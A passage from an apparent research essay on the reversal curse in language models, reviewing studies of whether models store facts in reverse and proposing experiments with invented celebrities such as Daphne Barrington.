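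The team also found a feature that responds to a whole question. In an earlier Gemma chat model, this feature was more active just before the model answered incorrectly. Given one question the model will answer correctly and one it will answer incorrectly, the feature distinguishes them about 73% of the time. This signal is closer to a judgement about a particular fact, but the model hasn't yet read or written a candidate answer, so there is no pair to assess.

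### Choosing from the options alone

A model can sometimes pick the right option without seeing the question. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) gave language models the answer choices from multiple-choice benchmarks and a few worked examples, but not the questions to be answered. In 11 of 12 cases, the models did significantly better than by always giving the most common answer, and larger models tended to do better than smaller ones. One possible reason is that right answers differ in style from wrong ones, for example because different people or programs wrote them.

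Familiarity can't explain success on the questions about invented celebrities. Their names all come from the same source, and a name that is right in one question is wrong in others, so a model can't identify the right answer from the options alone. It has to combine them with the question.

WikiProfile is more exposed to this problem because its right answers come from Wikipedia, whereas Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the distractors. If it wrote them to resemble the right answer, a model may be able to find that answer by picking the option most like the other three. Item familiarity could also help if the right answer is better known than the distractors. Running the benchmark without the questions would show how much of the multiple-choice score these cues can explain, and whether they help more in the reversed direction.

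Neither the known-entity features nor the success with options alone is evidence of pair familiarity. Pair familiarity doesn't include how the two are related, so a more direct test would change the relation in the question. One could ask the finetuned model who composed the music for "A Journey Through Time", and offer Barrington, three other celebrities and "none of these is known to have done so" as options. Barrington directed the film, and the training data don't mention its music. If the model only associates her with the film, it should choose her about as often as when the question asks for the director. Recalling that she directed it would instead favour the last option.

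## Stored but inaccessible knowledge

If pair familiarity were the whole explanation, a model could pick Daphne Barrington from a list without having the reversed fact. Calderon and colleagues hold that models do have such facts but fail to retrieve them when asked open questions, a problem they describe as lost keys rather than empty shelves. This explains something only if "inaccessible" means more than that the model gave a wrong answer. Philosophers face a similar problem with people, who often can't use something they know.

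### Access relative to a question

*Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) opens with an example from the early 1980s, when hackers prized "reverse phone books", which list entries by number instead of by name. A hacker could use one to see at once who had the number 545-3899. An ordinary phone book for the same area has the same entries, but finding the owner of a number in it means reading through hundreds of pages. Elga and Rayo call information accessible if it is immediately available. Following the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, they conclude that the same information can be accessible for one purpose and inaccessible for another.

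People's memories can work like this too. Elga and Rayo imagine a man called Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she's the person in 23-H. But if someone asks him for the name of the person in 23-H, he says he knows it but can't answer. If we simply say that Jack believes Ogden lives in 23-H, we wrongly predict that he can answer both questions, and if we say that he doesn't believe it, we wrongly predict that he can answer neither.

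Elga and Rayo therefore describe what a person can access relative to each question, in what they call an access table. For a chat model trained on name-first facts, it might look like this:

| Question | What the model can access |
|---|---|
| "Who is Daphne Barrington?" | She directed "A Journey Through Time" |
| "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" | Nothing relevant |
| The same question, with four names | Barrington directed it |

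Such a table doesn't specify how the model gets its answers. Elga and Rayo intend this, and illustrate it with Rohit Parikh's comparison to a customer who wants a book quickly and doesn't care whether the seller has it in a warehouse or prints it on demand. But this difference matters for the reversal curse. A model may have an association that leads from the film to Barrington, or it may work out the reversed fact when asked, using what it learned about her name.

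### A word ending in "mt"

Many people can't think of an English word that ends in "mt", even though they know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it. When they hear the answer, they agree at once and may feel that they knew it already.

The "mt" version comes from Elga and Rayo. In a footnote, they say that they based the puzzle, and the "I knew that already" argument, on an example in Lawrence Powers's *Knowledge by Deduction* (1978) that uses the word "deny". They also cite a related example about factoring in Stalnaker's *The Problem of Logical Omniscience* (1991). Logical omniscience is the unrealistic assumption that people know everything that follows from what they know.

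Elga and Rayo say that solving the puzzle makes old information accessible for a new purpose. Others would say that the solver also learns something new. Elga and Rayo doubt this and refer readers to other work, including their companion paper, *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021).

Before seeing the word, the person could recognise "dreamt" as English and spell it. Both abilities start from the word, whereas the puzzle gives only its ending. Agreeing about "dreamt" doesn't show that the person had any way to get from the ending to the word. Someone whose memory worked like a dictionary, with words ordered by their first letters, would react the same way. Showing the word replaces the hard task of finding it with the easy task of checking it, and answer options may do the same for a model.

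"The model has the reversed fact" can mean two things. The weak claim is that a long enough search through what the model has learned would find the answer, just as reading through a phone book would eventually find the owner of a number. This claim holds for Barrington if a model can name her and recall her film. The strong claim is that the model has a reverse association, which leads from the film to Barrington even when nothing else supplies her name. Calderon and colleagues' conclusion that models have learned the association in both directions requires the strong claim.

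People can solve the "mt" puzzle without a reverse association. They might run through past tenses such as "burnt", "learnt" and "leapt", checking how each one ends, until they reach "dreamt". In a similar example from Elga and Rayo, many people can't say whether they loop a shoelace around their right thumb until they tie their shoes or imagine doing so.

### Hidden knowledge in internal states

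A model may store facts that don't appear in its answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Inside-Out* by comparing scores based on a model's outputs with scores based on its internal states. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2) on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book or which company makes a certain product.

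For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and had another language model mark them. They added the reference answer if it wasn't among the samples. They then scored every answer and measured knowledge of the fact as

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

A model with K = 1 ranks every right answer above every wrong one. The output-based scores were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear classifier that the team trained to tell right answers from wrong ones, using the model's internal state after it processed the question and a candidate answer. The team trained the classifier on separate questions to keep it from learning the test facts.

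The classifier ranked answers better than any output-based score for all three models and all four relations in the test. Its K was on average 40% higher than the best output-based score's (57% higher for Gemma and 14% for Llama). For 9% of the questions, it ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". When asked to judge the answers, it gave both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" a 0.98 probability of being true. Only the classifier ranked both "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above all the wrong answers.

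These results don't show that models store facts in reverse. Each question template runs in only one direction, for instance from a book to its author, so the study doesn't compare directions. Adding reversed questions wouldn't show it either, because the classifier uses the model's state after it has read the candidate answer. If that candidate were Barrington's name, the model could recall her film from it, just as it could in multiple choice. The classifier might also be detecting how familiar the model is with the pairing of subject and answer.

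The study shows that a gap between recognising and producing an answer isn't limited to reversed questions. The probability of "True" was the best output-based score in every setting, so the models were better at judging an answer than at generating it. However, some of these questions may have reversed the order of the training text, which could name an author before the book.

Researchers looking for a reverse association would have to examine the model's internal state after it has read only the question. They could train a classifier on questions in the trained direction to identify the right name from that state, then apply it to reversed questions about other people. If the classifier picked out Barrington after a question about her film, the model would have retrieved her name from the film without being shown it. A failure would be weaker evidence that the association is absent, since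 a simple classifier might miss it.

### Reversed questions with thinking

On WikiProfile, thinking narrows GPT-5's gap between directions from nine points to two. The table gives the model's results for the facts it encodes. The last two rows can be derived from the first two.

| | Direct questions | Reversed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled without thinking | 82.9% | 74% |
| Gain from thinking | 12 points | 19 points |
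| Recalled with or without thinking | about 95% | about 93% |
| Share of failures that thinking recovers | about 70% | about 73% |

Thinking recovered about the same share of GPT-5's recall failures in both directions. Because GPT-5 had failed on more reversed questions, thinking recovered more facts there and narrowed the gap. Calderon and colleagues stress that thinking helps most where recall is weakest, but this result doesn't require thinking to work differently on reversed questions.

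With thinking, Gemini-3-Pro gained 20.1 points on facts from the least visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 11.3 points on those from the most visited fifth. But it recovered a smaller share of its failures on the rare facts, about 55% compared with 73% on the popular ones.

Thinking narrowed the gap between the two directions in nine of the thirteen models. The exceptions were Gemini-2.5-Flash and models from the Gemma 3 family. Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1 were not specially trained to think, so they were prompted to reason step by step.

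Calderon and colleagues also found that, in models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model encoded but didn't otherwise know. For facts that the model didn't encode, the rate was 5–20% according to the paper's main text, but 5–15% according to a figure caption and the team's August 2026 summary. These rates cover direct questions as well as reversed ones. A model counts as knowing a fact only if it answers both direct questions and both reversed questions correctly, so for some recovered facts, the model had failed only on a direct question.

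### Why Calderon and colleagues credit recall

The team considers three ways in which thinking could help, using the question of where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester):

- Response diversity: thinking makes answers more varied, so one of several attempts is more likely to be right.
- Inference: the model recalls that Oasis came from Manchester and that new bands there often played the Boardwalk, and works out the answer.
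- Recall facilitation: the model has stored the fact itself, and thinking helps it to retrieve it.

To test whether response diversity explained the results, the researchers estimated how many questions each model would get right in at least a given share of its attempts. More varied answers should raise the number of questions a model gets right at least once, but not the number it gets right almost every time. Thinking raised both numbers in the models trained to think. Step-by-step prompting raised the first number but lowered the second in the three larger Gemma 3 models, as expected if it made their answers more varied.

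Calderon and colleagues give two reasons for preferring recall facilitation to inference as an explanation. First, thinking mainly recovers encoded facts, as expected if it helps a model retrieve them. They acknowledge that inference could produce some of this difference between encoded and unencoded facts, because a model that hasn't encoded a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. Second, each question concerns a single fact, so the model doesn't need a chain of deductions to answer it.

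This is a reasonable case that thinking helps models use stored facts, but it doesn't show that a reversed fact recovered by thinking was stored in reverse.

### Proposing answers and checking them

A model that can think before answering can write its own list of options. If asked which band Bobby Paterson formed with three members of Friends Again, it could list Scottish bands of the 1980s, recall each band's bassist, and choose the band whose bassist was Paterson. It would need only the link from the band to its bassist, which is also the direction that WikiProfile's encoding tasks test.

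Calderon and colleagues' evidence fits this procedure just as well. A model that can reliably check its candidates will be right consistently across attempts. It will do much better on encoded facts, because it has nothing to check the candidates against when a fact isn't encoded. It also doesn't have to deduce anything from a chain of other facts. The procedure even counts as recall facilitation by the team's definition, since it retrieves an encoded fact. Their conclusion that thinking helps models use stored facts can therefore be right even if the models have no reverse associations.

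Name-first training on the invented celebrities teaches a model to open sentences with their names and to continue each name with the right description. In principle, those two abilities are enough for the model to answer every reversed question by going through all the names and checking each one's description.

How well this works depends on the accuracy of the checks. Suppose the model lists n names and includes the right one with probability c. When it checks the right name, it recalls the description with probability h. For each wrong name, it mistakenly accepts the description in the question with probability f. If these outcomes are independent and the model succeeds only when it accepts the right name and no other, then

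P(success) = c × h × (1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹

Suppose a model lists all 30 name-first celebrities (c = 1) and recalls the right description 95% of the time. It would answer 71% of the questions correctly if it wrongly accepted 1% of the other names, but only 21% if it wrongly accepted 5%.

Such mistakes are a risk because the prompt already contains the description, and a model can attach it to the wrong name, as LLaMA2-13B-chat did with Xavier Pendleton. A useful check has to draw on what the model learned about the name rather than the wording of the question.

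### Filler text and related facts

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied how thinking helps models answer simple factual questions. They used models whose thinking can be switched on or off, and ran their most detailed experiments on Gemini-2.5-Flash. The questions came from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 hard factual questions, and EntityQuestions, which also supplied the questions for *Inside-Out*.

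In the first experiment, researchers replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original thinking. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Repeating the sentence worked better than writing it once, so the benefit didn't come just from switching the model to its thinking mode. The additional text apparently lets the model do more internal computation. In one example, the model gave the wrong year for Mary Engle Pennington's induction into the US National Inventors Hall of Fame, but gave the right year when the sentence was repeated enough times.

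With real thinking, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9% on slightly smaller sets of the same questions. Filler therefore seems to provide much of the gain on a single attempt. But it never matched real thinking on the team's main measure, which compares the chances of at least one right answer in up to 100 attempts, giving more weight to larger numbers of attempts.

To find out what the content of the thinking adds, the team extracted the facts that the model had recalled while thinking. They removed any that only repeated the question, or that gave the right answer or the model's own final answer. Putting the remaining facts in the prompt with thinking switched off recovered most of the gain from thinking, and worked clearly better than filler of similar length.

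The right answer could still appear in this list if no statement linked it to the question. For a reversed question, its presence could work like a multiple-choice option. A second, stricter filter removed every fact that mentioned the right answer. The list then helped less, but still considerably more than filler, so related facts can help even when they don't contain the answer.

In one example, a model asked to name the tenth king of Nepal gave the wrong name without thinking. While thinking, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. It also answered correctly when given the other facts it had recalled, without the statement that identified Birendra as the tenth. Going through the kings in their usual order let the model find the name without needing a direct association from "tenth" to "Birendra".

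Gekhman and colleagues report that when the model thinks about simple questions, it tends to list candidate answers, recall relevant facts or describe a plan for searching. They don't compare direct and reversed questions, and their experiments isolate the effect of related facts but not the effect of proposing and rejecting candidates.

Their results also suggest that false facts make models more likely to answer wrongly. On EntityQuestions, the model answered correctly in 71.1% of cases when all the facts in its thinking were true, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. Much of this difference could arise because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers. The team therefore compared attempts at the same question and found a smaller effect in the same direction. A model that checks candidates against invented biographies would have the same problem.

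### What thinking traces would have to show

If researchers had the text a model wrote while thinking about each reversed question, they could check whether it was proposing answers and testing them. If it was, the right name should often appear before the model connects it to the question, and wrong names should appear with facts that rule them out. The text should also be longer when there are more plausible candidates, and the model should rarely succeed when it never proposes the right name.

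If thinking instead made a reverse association easier to use, the model could produce the right name soon after restating the description, without first listing candidates. This would be weaker evidence than it looks, because the model may have proposed and checked names without writing them down. The filler experiment shows that a model's written thinking needn't contain the computation that helps it.

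Reading the text is therefore not enough, and researchers would have to change the thinking itself. They could replace it with filler on reversed questions. If the gain from thinking disappeared, that would show that the model needs the content, which could be a list of candidates or other related facts. They could then test which content matters by removing the wrong candidates, the related facts or the right name in turn.

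A more direct test would be to change the fact in the trained direction. Researchers could edit a name-first model so that Barrington's name leads to another film, then ask it, with thinking enabled, who directed "A Journey Through Time". If the model had been checking names against the facts stored about them, it should now reject Barrington. If it still named her as often as before, it would have to be relying on something the edit left intact, possibly a reverse association. The edit would have to hold when the model thinks as well as in short answers.

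The invented celebrities are the best place to start because each name-first fact appears in the training text in only one order, unlike many real facts. If thinking let a model name Barrington from her film, that alone would show that a model can reach the answer after training in only one direction.

### When "inaccessible" explains the failure

Elga and Rayo warn that an access table can become just a list of what someone does in each situation. If every question gets its own row, the table explains nothing. The claim that the reversed fact is inaccessible to open questions likewise explains nothing when the only evidence is that the model fails open questions and passes multiple-choice ones.

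Elga and Rayo's remedy is to describe the conditions broadly enough to reveal a pattern. Calderon and colleagues attempt this by proposing that recall gets harder the more a question differs from the context, wording and order in which the model learned the fact. This proposal makes predictions about questions beyond the reversal curse. But their results don't support the part about wording, since models did no worse on conversational questions than on ones that closely followed the article. The pattern they found concerns direction and popularity, and direction is what they were trying to explain.

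The claim would be more informative if it predicted an effect that forward recall doesn't. A reverse association should make Barrington's name more likely after her description, but the small Llama-7b experiment didn't find this increase. If more probable names are keeping the model from producing the right one, then blocking the names it learned to write after descriptions should make it answer her description with Barrington's name more often than with those of other celebrities whose names came before their descriptions in training.

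Practice at reversing might also make stored associations usable. The 2023 training data described 30 celebrities in both orders, which gave the models some practice but didn't help them reverse the other facts. Thirty examples may have been too few, but one would expect the same result if the models had stored no reverse associations.

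## One stored fact or two, and what inference requires

A model that correctly answers both "Who is Daphne Barrington?" and "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" might use one stored fact for both questions or a separate one for each. A direction-neutral representation is a single stored fact that the model uses to answer questions in both directions. As with people's recall of word pairs, correct answers in both directions don't show that a model has such a representation.

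A better test is to change the fact in one direction and check whether it also changes in the other. If both questions depend on one representation, training on the name-first sentence should also improve answers about the film, and an edit to the fact should take effect in both directions. With ordinary finetuning and editing, the change does not carry over when the reversed question is open-ended. Researchers can also check whether a fact and its reverse are more closely related inside the model than two unrelated facts, as they should be if they share a representation.

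### Why ordinary training may store only one direction

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, calculated which weights change when a model learns a fact in one order. Their simplest model reads one token, x, and gives each possible next token, y, a score:

score(y | x) = xᵀ Θ y

Here x and y are vectors that represent the tokens, and Θ is a square table of adjustable weights. In the simplest case, each token's vector has a single 1 and is otherwise 0, so the score is the number in x's row and y's column. Suppose Barrington's name and her film's title are one token each. Learning to write the film's title after her name raises a number in Barrington's row. The reversed question depends on the film's row, which this training doesn't change.

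Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for a one-layer transformer, assuming, among other things, that the weights start at zero. The training data include other facts in both orders, from which the model could learn that the two relations are inverses. Still, the probability of the right answer approaches 1 in the trained direction but never exceeds chance in the reversed one. The weights that lead from B to A stay at zero, so this model has not stored a reversed fact that it could retrieve.

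The team then trained a 24-layer model in the style of GPT-2 on 140 invented pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in only one. For those 60, the right answer to the reversed question was again no more probable than a random guess. The model's scores for A after reading B alone were also close to zero, but these scores are outputs, so they could miss an association inside the network that doesn't reach the output.

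In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) treat the reversal curse as one case of a wider problem. A model could predict the tokens of a text of length D in D! different orders, but left-to-right training covers only one of them.

This explains why adding copies of the training text with the token order reversed doesn't help. To name the director, a model has to write "Daphne" and then "Barrington" after reading the title, but the reversed copy has her surname first. In a test with invented keys and values, left-to-right models retrieved every value from its key but no key from its value, with or without the reversed copies. A model that learned by filling in blanks got everything right in both directions, provided the share of blanked-out tokens varied from text to text.

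Kitouni and colleagues also used biographies of 10,000 invented people, a dataset from Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li's research on how models store and manipulate knowledge. A left-to-right model could give everyone's birth date from their name, but nobody's name from their birth date. Training with a varying share of blanks raised the score for recalling names from birth dates to 68%. That score was still improving long after the model had learned all the dates. If one representation served both questions, the two scores would probably rise together. The delay suggests that the model was learning two things, although a full name may just be harder to produce than a date.

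### Looking for one representation in models that can reverse

Coda-Forno and colleagues examined models trained in ways that overcome the reversal curse. In masked language modelling, a model fills in blanks using the words on both sides. In masked finetuning, a left-to-right model reads a sentence with some words blanked out and has to write out the whole sentence. Given "____ is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", for instance, it has to write the complete sentence, starting with Barrington's name.

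The training data included many facts in both orders, but the test covered only facts that had appeared in one order. The table shows how often the models produced the source, the entity that came first in the training sentence, when given the other entity.

| Dataset | Masked language modelling | Masked finetuning | Source never blanked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
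| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Standard next-token training scored close to zero. The two successful methods are hard to compare on the nonsense words and celebrities because the team used BERT-Large (340 million parameters) for one and Gemma 3 (4 billion) for the other.

Both methods depend on blanking out the source. When the researchers stopped doing so, the models could no longer reverse any fact, as the last column shows. In masked finetuning, a model still had to write Barrington's name as part of the full sentence, but it could copy the name from the version it had just read. To learn the reversed direction, a model apparently has to work out the name from the rest of the sentence.

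This dependence also applies when the question keeps the order of the training text. In another experiment, a masked language model was trained on sentences that all contained B, but it was never trained to predict B. It then scored 0% at filling in B in the original sentence. Repeated exposure to an entity doesn't by itself enable a model to produce it.

The successful models had learned more than an association between two entities. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", they never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp", as they would have if they had only linked the two words.

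To find out whether a fact and its reverse share a representation, the team compared the model's internal states for the two. For each of 20 facts, they recorded the activity in the feed-forward layers at the point where the model has to supply the missing entity. They measured how far apart two such states u and v were by their cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. With both training methods, the state for a fact was far from the state for its reverse. In the masked language model, the state for the reverse was about as distant as the state for an unrelated fact.

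This is evidence against a single shared state, but weaker evidence that the weights store the fact twice. One state has to lead to a film title and the other to a person's name, so the two would differ somewhat even if the model retrieved both answers from the same place in its weights.

The two states could also be far apart but connected in a regular way. In some representations of words, the step from "man" to "king" is nearly the same as the step from "woman" to "queen". If a similar step led from every fact to its reverse, a model could use it to reverse new facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues therefore calculated two kinds of difference:

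Δ_rev = state for a fact − state for its reverse

Δ_other = state for a fact − state for a different fact

A linear classifier was trained to distinguish pairs containing a fact and its reverse from pairs containing two different facts. After masked finetuning, it could not do this even when the different facts were unrelated. After masked language modelling, it had trouble mainly when the different facts were about the same source. The step from a fact to its reverse did not stand out in either case.

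The team concludes that both methods probably store the two directions as separate entries. They note that their classifier detects only linear structure, so a more complicated mapping between the directions could exist. The two analyses also give conflicting results on which method groups facts more strongly by source.

Kitouni and colleagues' plots hint at more structure than this. After training with a varying share of blanks, the model's representations of entities formed a pattern that repeated with a regular shift, even for entities it had never seen in reverse. Left-to-right training produced no such pattern. But the plots reduce the representations to two dimensions, show entities instead of whole facts, and come without a statistical test.

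Jeon and colleagues suggest how a model could reverse facts well while storing each one as two separate entries. In their one-layer masked diffusion model, a weight Y_{A,B} determines how strongly B supports filling a blank with A. The weight is the same whether B comes before or after the blank, so training on "____ is B" also helps the model complete "B is ____". Filling a blank with B when A is present uses a different weight, Y_{B,A}. The model therefore has two entries for each fact, and neither is tied to one word order.

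All these models were trained to predict the source. Lin and colleagues' chat models, which recognise reversed facts but rarely produce them, had no such training for the name-first facts. The experiments therefore don't show how the chat models represent those facts, but they give little reason to expect a direction-neutral representation.

### One entity in two roles

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suspect that the reversal curse starts with how a model represents Barrington. The model forms one representation of her in its lower layers when it reads her name, and another in its upper layers when it is about to write it. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that the two match, so what the model learns about her as the subject of a sentence may not carry over when she is the answer. Wang and Sun call this a failure of binding, a term from neuroscience for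 combining scattered information into one percept or concept.

The first experiment tested transformers on facts without names. Each entity was a single learnable vector, and the model predicted an answer by comparing its output with the vectors of all entities and relations. The training data contained six pairs of inverse relations. It included both directions of every fact for one group of entities, and only one direction for another group.

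The models could reverse the second group's facts with no change to the architecture or training objective. Wang and Sun measured this by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1/rank, where rank is the right answer's position in the model's ordering of candidates. A model that always ranked the right answer first would score 1, and one that always ranked it second would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 with 2,500 entities in the first group, and from 0.86 to 0.98 with 100,000. These figures are slightly inflated because Wang and Sun reported each model's best test score during training.

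This seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues, whose models also represented each entity by one token but never learned to reverse facts. The amount of data may explain much of the difference, since their 24-layer model was trained on only 140 pairs in both orders. Their proof also treats the weight from A to B and the weight from B to A as independent, but if one vector represents an entity both as subject and as answer, learning in one direction can affect the other.

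When Wang and Sun gave the entities names of two tokens each, like a first name and a surname, the same kind of model failed completely. Accuracy on reversals was 0.0% whatever the depth of the network. Besides the mismatch between the two roles, they blame interference between similar names. A model recognises two people called Daphne partly with the same internal units, so learning about one of them shifts its representation of the other. For two entities a and b in the same training step, the change in a is

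Δa = −η |α|² ∂L/∂a − η (α · β) ∂L/∂b

where η is the size of the step, L is the prediction error, and α and β are the activations that the two names produce. The first term corrects a's own error. The second changes a in response to b's error, and it grows with the overlap between the names.

Wang and Sun tried to fix each problem in turn. To make the two roles match, they used a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in which the model predicts the next entity's representation instead of its name, using representations from the same lower layers that process names. This made reversal possible, but performance fell as the network got deeper and as more entities shared a name. In deeper models, performance dropped almost to zero when each first name and surname belonged to 20 entities.

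To reduce the interference, they added a memory layer, which in effect gives each distinct name its own vector. This improved reversal a great deal. A memory layer without the JEPA design didn't help, so the mismatch between roles was a separate problem.

Training on one direction of a new fact improved the other, which is the best evidence from this kind of test that a network can learn a fact in a direction-neutral way. But Wang and Sun acknowledge that they built knowledge of the task into the design. They had to specify where in the network the entities would be represented, and the memory layer would interfere if two names referred to the same person. The experiments also show only that the model shares its representation of the entity, and nobody has compared the internal states for a fact and its reverse in this architecture.

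### Learning the reverse as a by-product

The Identity Bridge recipe produces some reversals without a new architecture or any reversed facts. In theory, it only requires adding sentences that lead from an entity to itself. To explain why this helps, Ma and colleagues show that gradient descent on their one-layer transformer favours weight matrices with a small nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it tends to be small when the matrix contains few independent patterns.

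A simplified example with one couple, omitting the words for the relation, shows the effect. Each column is an entity in the question, each row is a possible answer, and w is the weight needed for the reversal from Bob to Alice.

| Answer | Question about Alice | Question about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | w |
| Bob | 1 | 1 |

The forward fact sets the lower-left weight to 1, and the identity sentences set the two diagonal weights to 1. With w = 0, the nuclear norm is √5, or about 2.24. With w = 1, both rows are the same and the norm falls to 2, its minimum. The tendency towards simple matrices therefore moves w to 1, which encodes the reversed fact. Without the identity sentences, the diagonal weights are 0 and the norm is 1 + w for any positive w, so the simplest solution leaves w at 0.

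In a pretrained model, the plain sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" was not enough. Llama-3.2-1B reached about 50% only after Ma and colleagues rewrote it as a question about Alice's husband. They finetuned the model on three kinds of question and answer:

- "The name of Alice's husband is?" "Bob." (repeated six times)
- "The wife of Alice's husband is?" "Alice."
- "The name of Bob is?" "Bob."

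The model never sees Bob's wife identified as Alice. But it learns that Alice's husband is named Bob, and that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice. If it treats "Bob" and "Alice's husband" as referring to the same person, it can conclude that Bob's wife is Alice.

This recipe also requires the model to produce Alice as an answer, which fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that the source must be a prediction target. But because her name is in the question, the model can learn to copy the name it sees. Early in training, it almost always answered that Bob's wife was Bob. This error became much rarer but never disappeared.

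The result also depends on how many tokens the names have. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were one-token numbers, about 50% for two-token names and 10% for three-token names. Wang and Sun likewise found that names of several tokens make reversal harder.

In the simplified example, the reversal still has its own weight, w, so the model doesn't use the forward weight in both directions. Learning the forward fact together with the identity sentences only makes it likely that w will grow too.

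### A two-step question that leaves out the name

A model that recognises Barrington's name might still be unable to use the reversed fact for anything else. One way to find out is to finetune it on two sentences in separate documents:

- "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'."
- "Daphne Barrington was born in Oslo."

The question is then where the director of "A Journey Through Time" was born. The options are Oslo and three cities where other invented celebrities were born. Barrington's name appears in neither the question nor the options. The model has to answer without reasoning first, because otherwise it could write down names and check what it knows about each.

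The model must go from the film to Barrington, which is the reversed direction, and then from Barrington to her birthplace, Oslo, which is the trained one. If it has a usable reverse association, it should do better than chance, even if it can't write her name when asked. A supporter of the stored-but-inaccessible view could reply that the model can use the association only when her name is in the prompt. The model would then fail here, but this version of the view is very hard to distinguish from forward recall starting from the options.

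Pair familiarity and forward recall from the options both predict a score at chance. The film and Oslo never occurred together in training, so the pair isn't familiar. Recalling what it has learned about Oslo won't lead the model to Barrington, because it learned to go only from her name to the city.

A good score would therefore be evidence of a reverse association. A score at chance would be harder to interpret, because the model might have trouble combining any two facts. Changing the order of the training sentences would provide the comparisons needed to interpret it. The arrows in this table show the trained directions.

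| Order of the director fact | Order of the birthplace fact | Trained links | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name first | Barrington → film, Barrington → Oslo | A reverse association from the film to Barrington |
| Title first | Name first | Film → Barrington → Oslo | Two recalls in a row |
| Name first | City first | Oslo → Barrington → film | Two recalls in a row, starting from an option |
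| Title first | City first | Film → Barrington, Oslo → Barrington | One recall from each end, then a match |

The second row is the main control. If the model fails there, its failure in the first row is not evidence about reversed facts. For the city-first versions, each celebrity would need a different invented birthplace, since the model associates a real city such as Oslo with far too many other things.

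Another variation would keep the name-first facts but list four possible directors, including Barrington, before the question. If the model can recall the facts only from name to film, its score should rise, because it could recall each person's film and then the right person's birthplace. If it already had a usable association from the film to Barrington, the list should make less difference.

### Combining facts that a model can recall

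The main control closely resembles an earlier experiment in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024), which finetuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about invented couples. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models then had to name the city where Russ's spouse was born. Both steps follow the direction in which the facts were trained.

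For 450 of the 693 chains, the training data also included the two-step question and its answer, so that the models could practise combining facts. The researchers tested the models on the other 243. The models answered the single-step questions perfectly and did well on two-step questions when they could reason in writing. When they had to answer immediately, they scored at chance. The two models that the team could check gave the right answers no higher probability than answers shuffled among the questions.

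The network may fail because it looks up the facts in the wrong order. If it stores Hay's birthplace in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage, it has already passed the layer with the birthplace by the time it identifies Hay. Balesni and colleagues therefore trained the first facts into the earlier layers and the second facts into later ones, but the models still failed. Training the network to represent Hay internally while it processed the question didn't help either.

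Zhu and colleagues derive the same failure from their one-layer model. After learning A → B and B → C separately, the model is no more likely than chance to go directly from A to C. This is because neither sentence changes the weight from A to C, which is similar to their explanation of the reversal curse.

So a model would probably score at chance on the basic form of the test about Barrington's birthplace, even if it had a reverse association. Balesni and colleagues found conditions in which models can combine facts without writing out the intermediate steps. Models succeed if both facts appear in the same training document or in the prompt. They also often succeed if one fact is invented and the other comes from pretraining. For example, a model finetuned on "Kevin's favorite programming language is Python" could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite programming language.

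In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) regard failures to reverse facts and failures to combine them as the same problem. "Latent learning" means learning something that is of no use at the time, and the term comes from experiments with rats. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed in a maze, but went straight to the food or water when they later needed it.

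Lampinen and colleagues argue that language models mostly lack this ability. A model applies what it has learned only when the new task cues it, directly or by association. For example, Barrington's name among the options might lead the model to recall her film.

Their remedy is to retrieve the original text and put it in the prompt, where models can reverse and combine facts much more easily. In their experiments, a system that always retrieved the relevant text did better on many such tasks. Retrieval is useful in practice, but it would defeat the purpose of the Barrington test, which examines what the parameters alone can support.

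Wang and Sun show that reversed facts stored in a model's parameters can support inference. Suppose a model learns "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z". It can add the values to get 8, but to use Z in another sum, it must be able to get from Z back to 8. Their model with JEPA and a memory layer solved problems with an unknown value three such steps away from the known ones, among 400 to 6,500 facts, while ordinary transformers failed. It also outperformed o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models of early 2025, which had all the facts in the prompt and could reason at length. However, those are general-purpose models, and Wang and Sun's was specialised.

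### A version that could succeed

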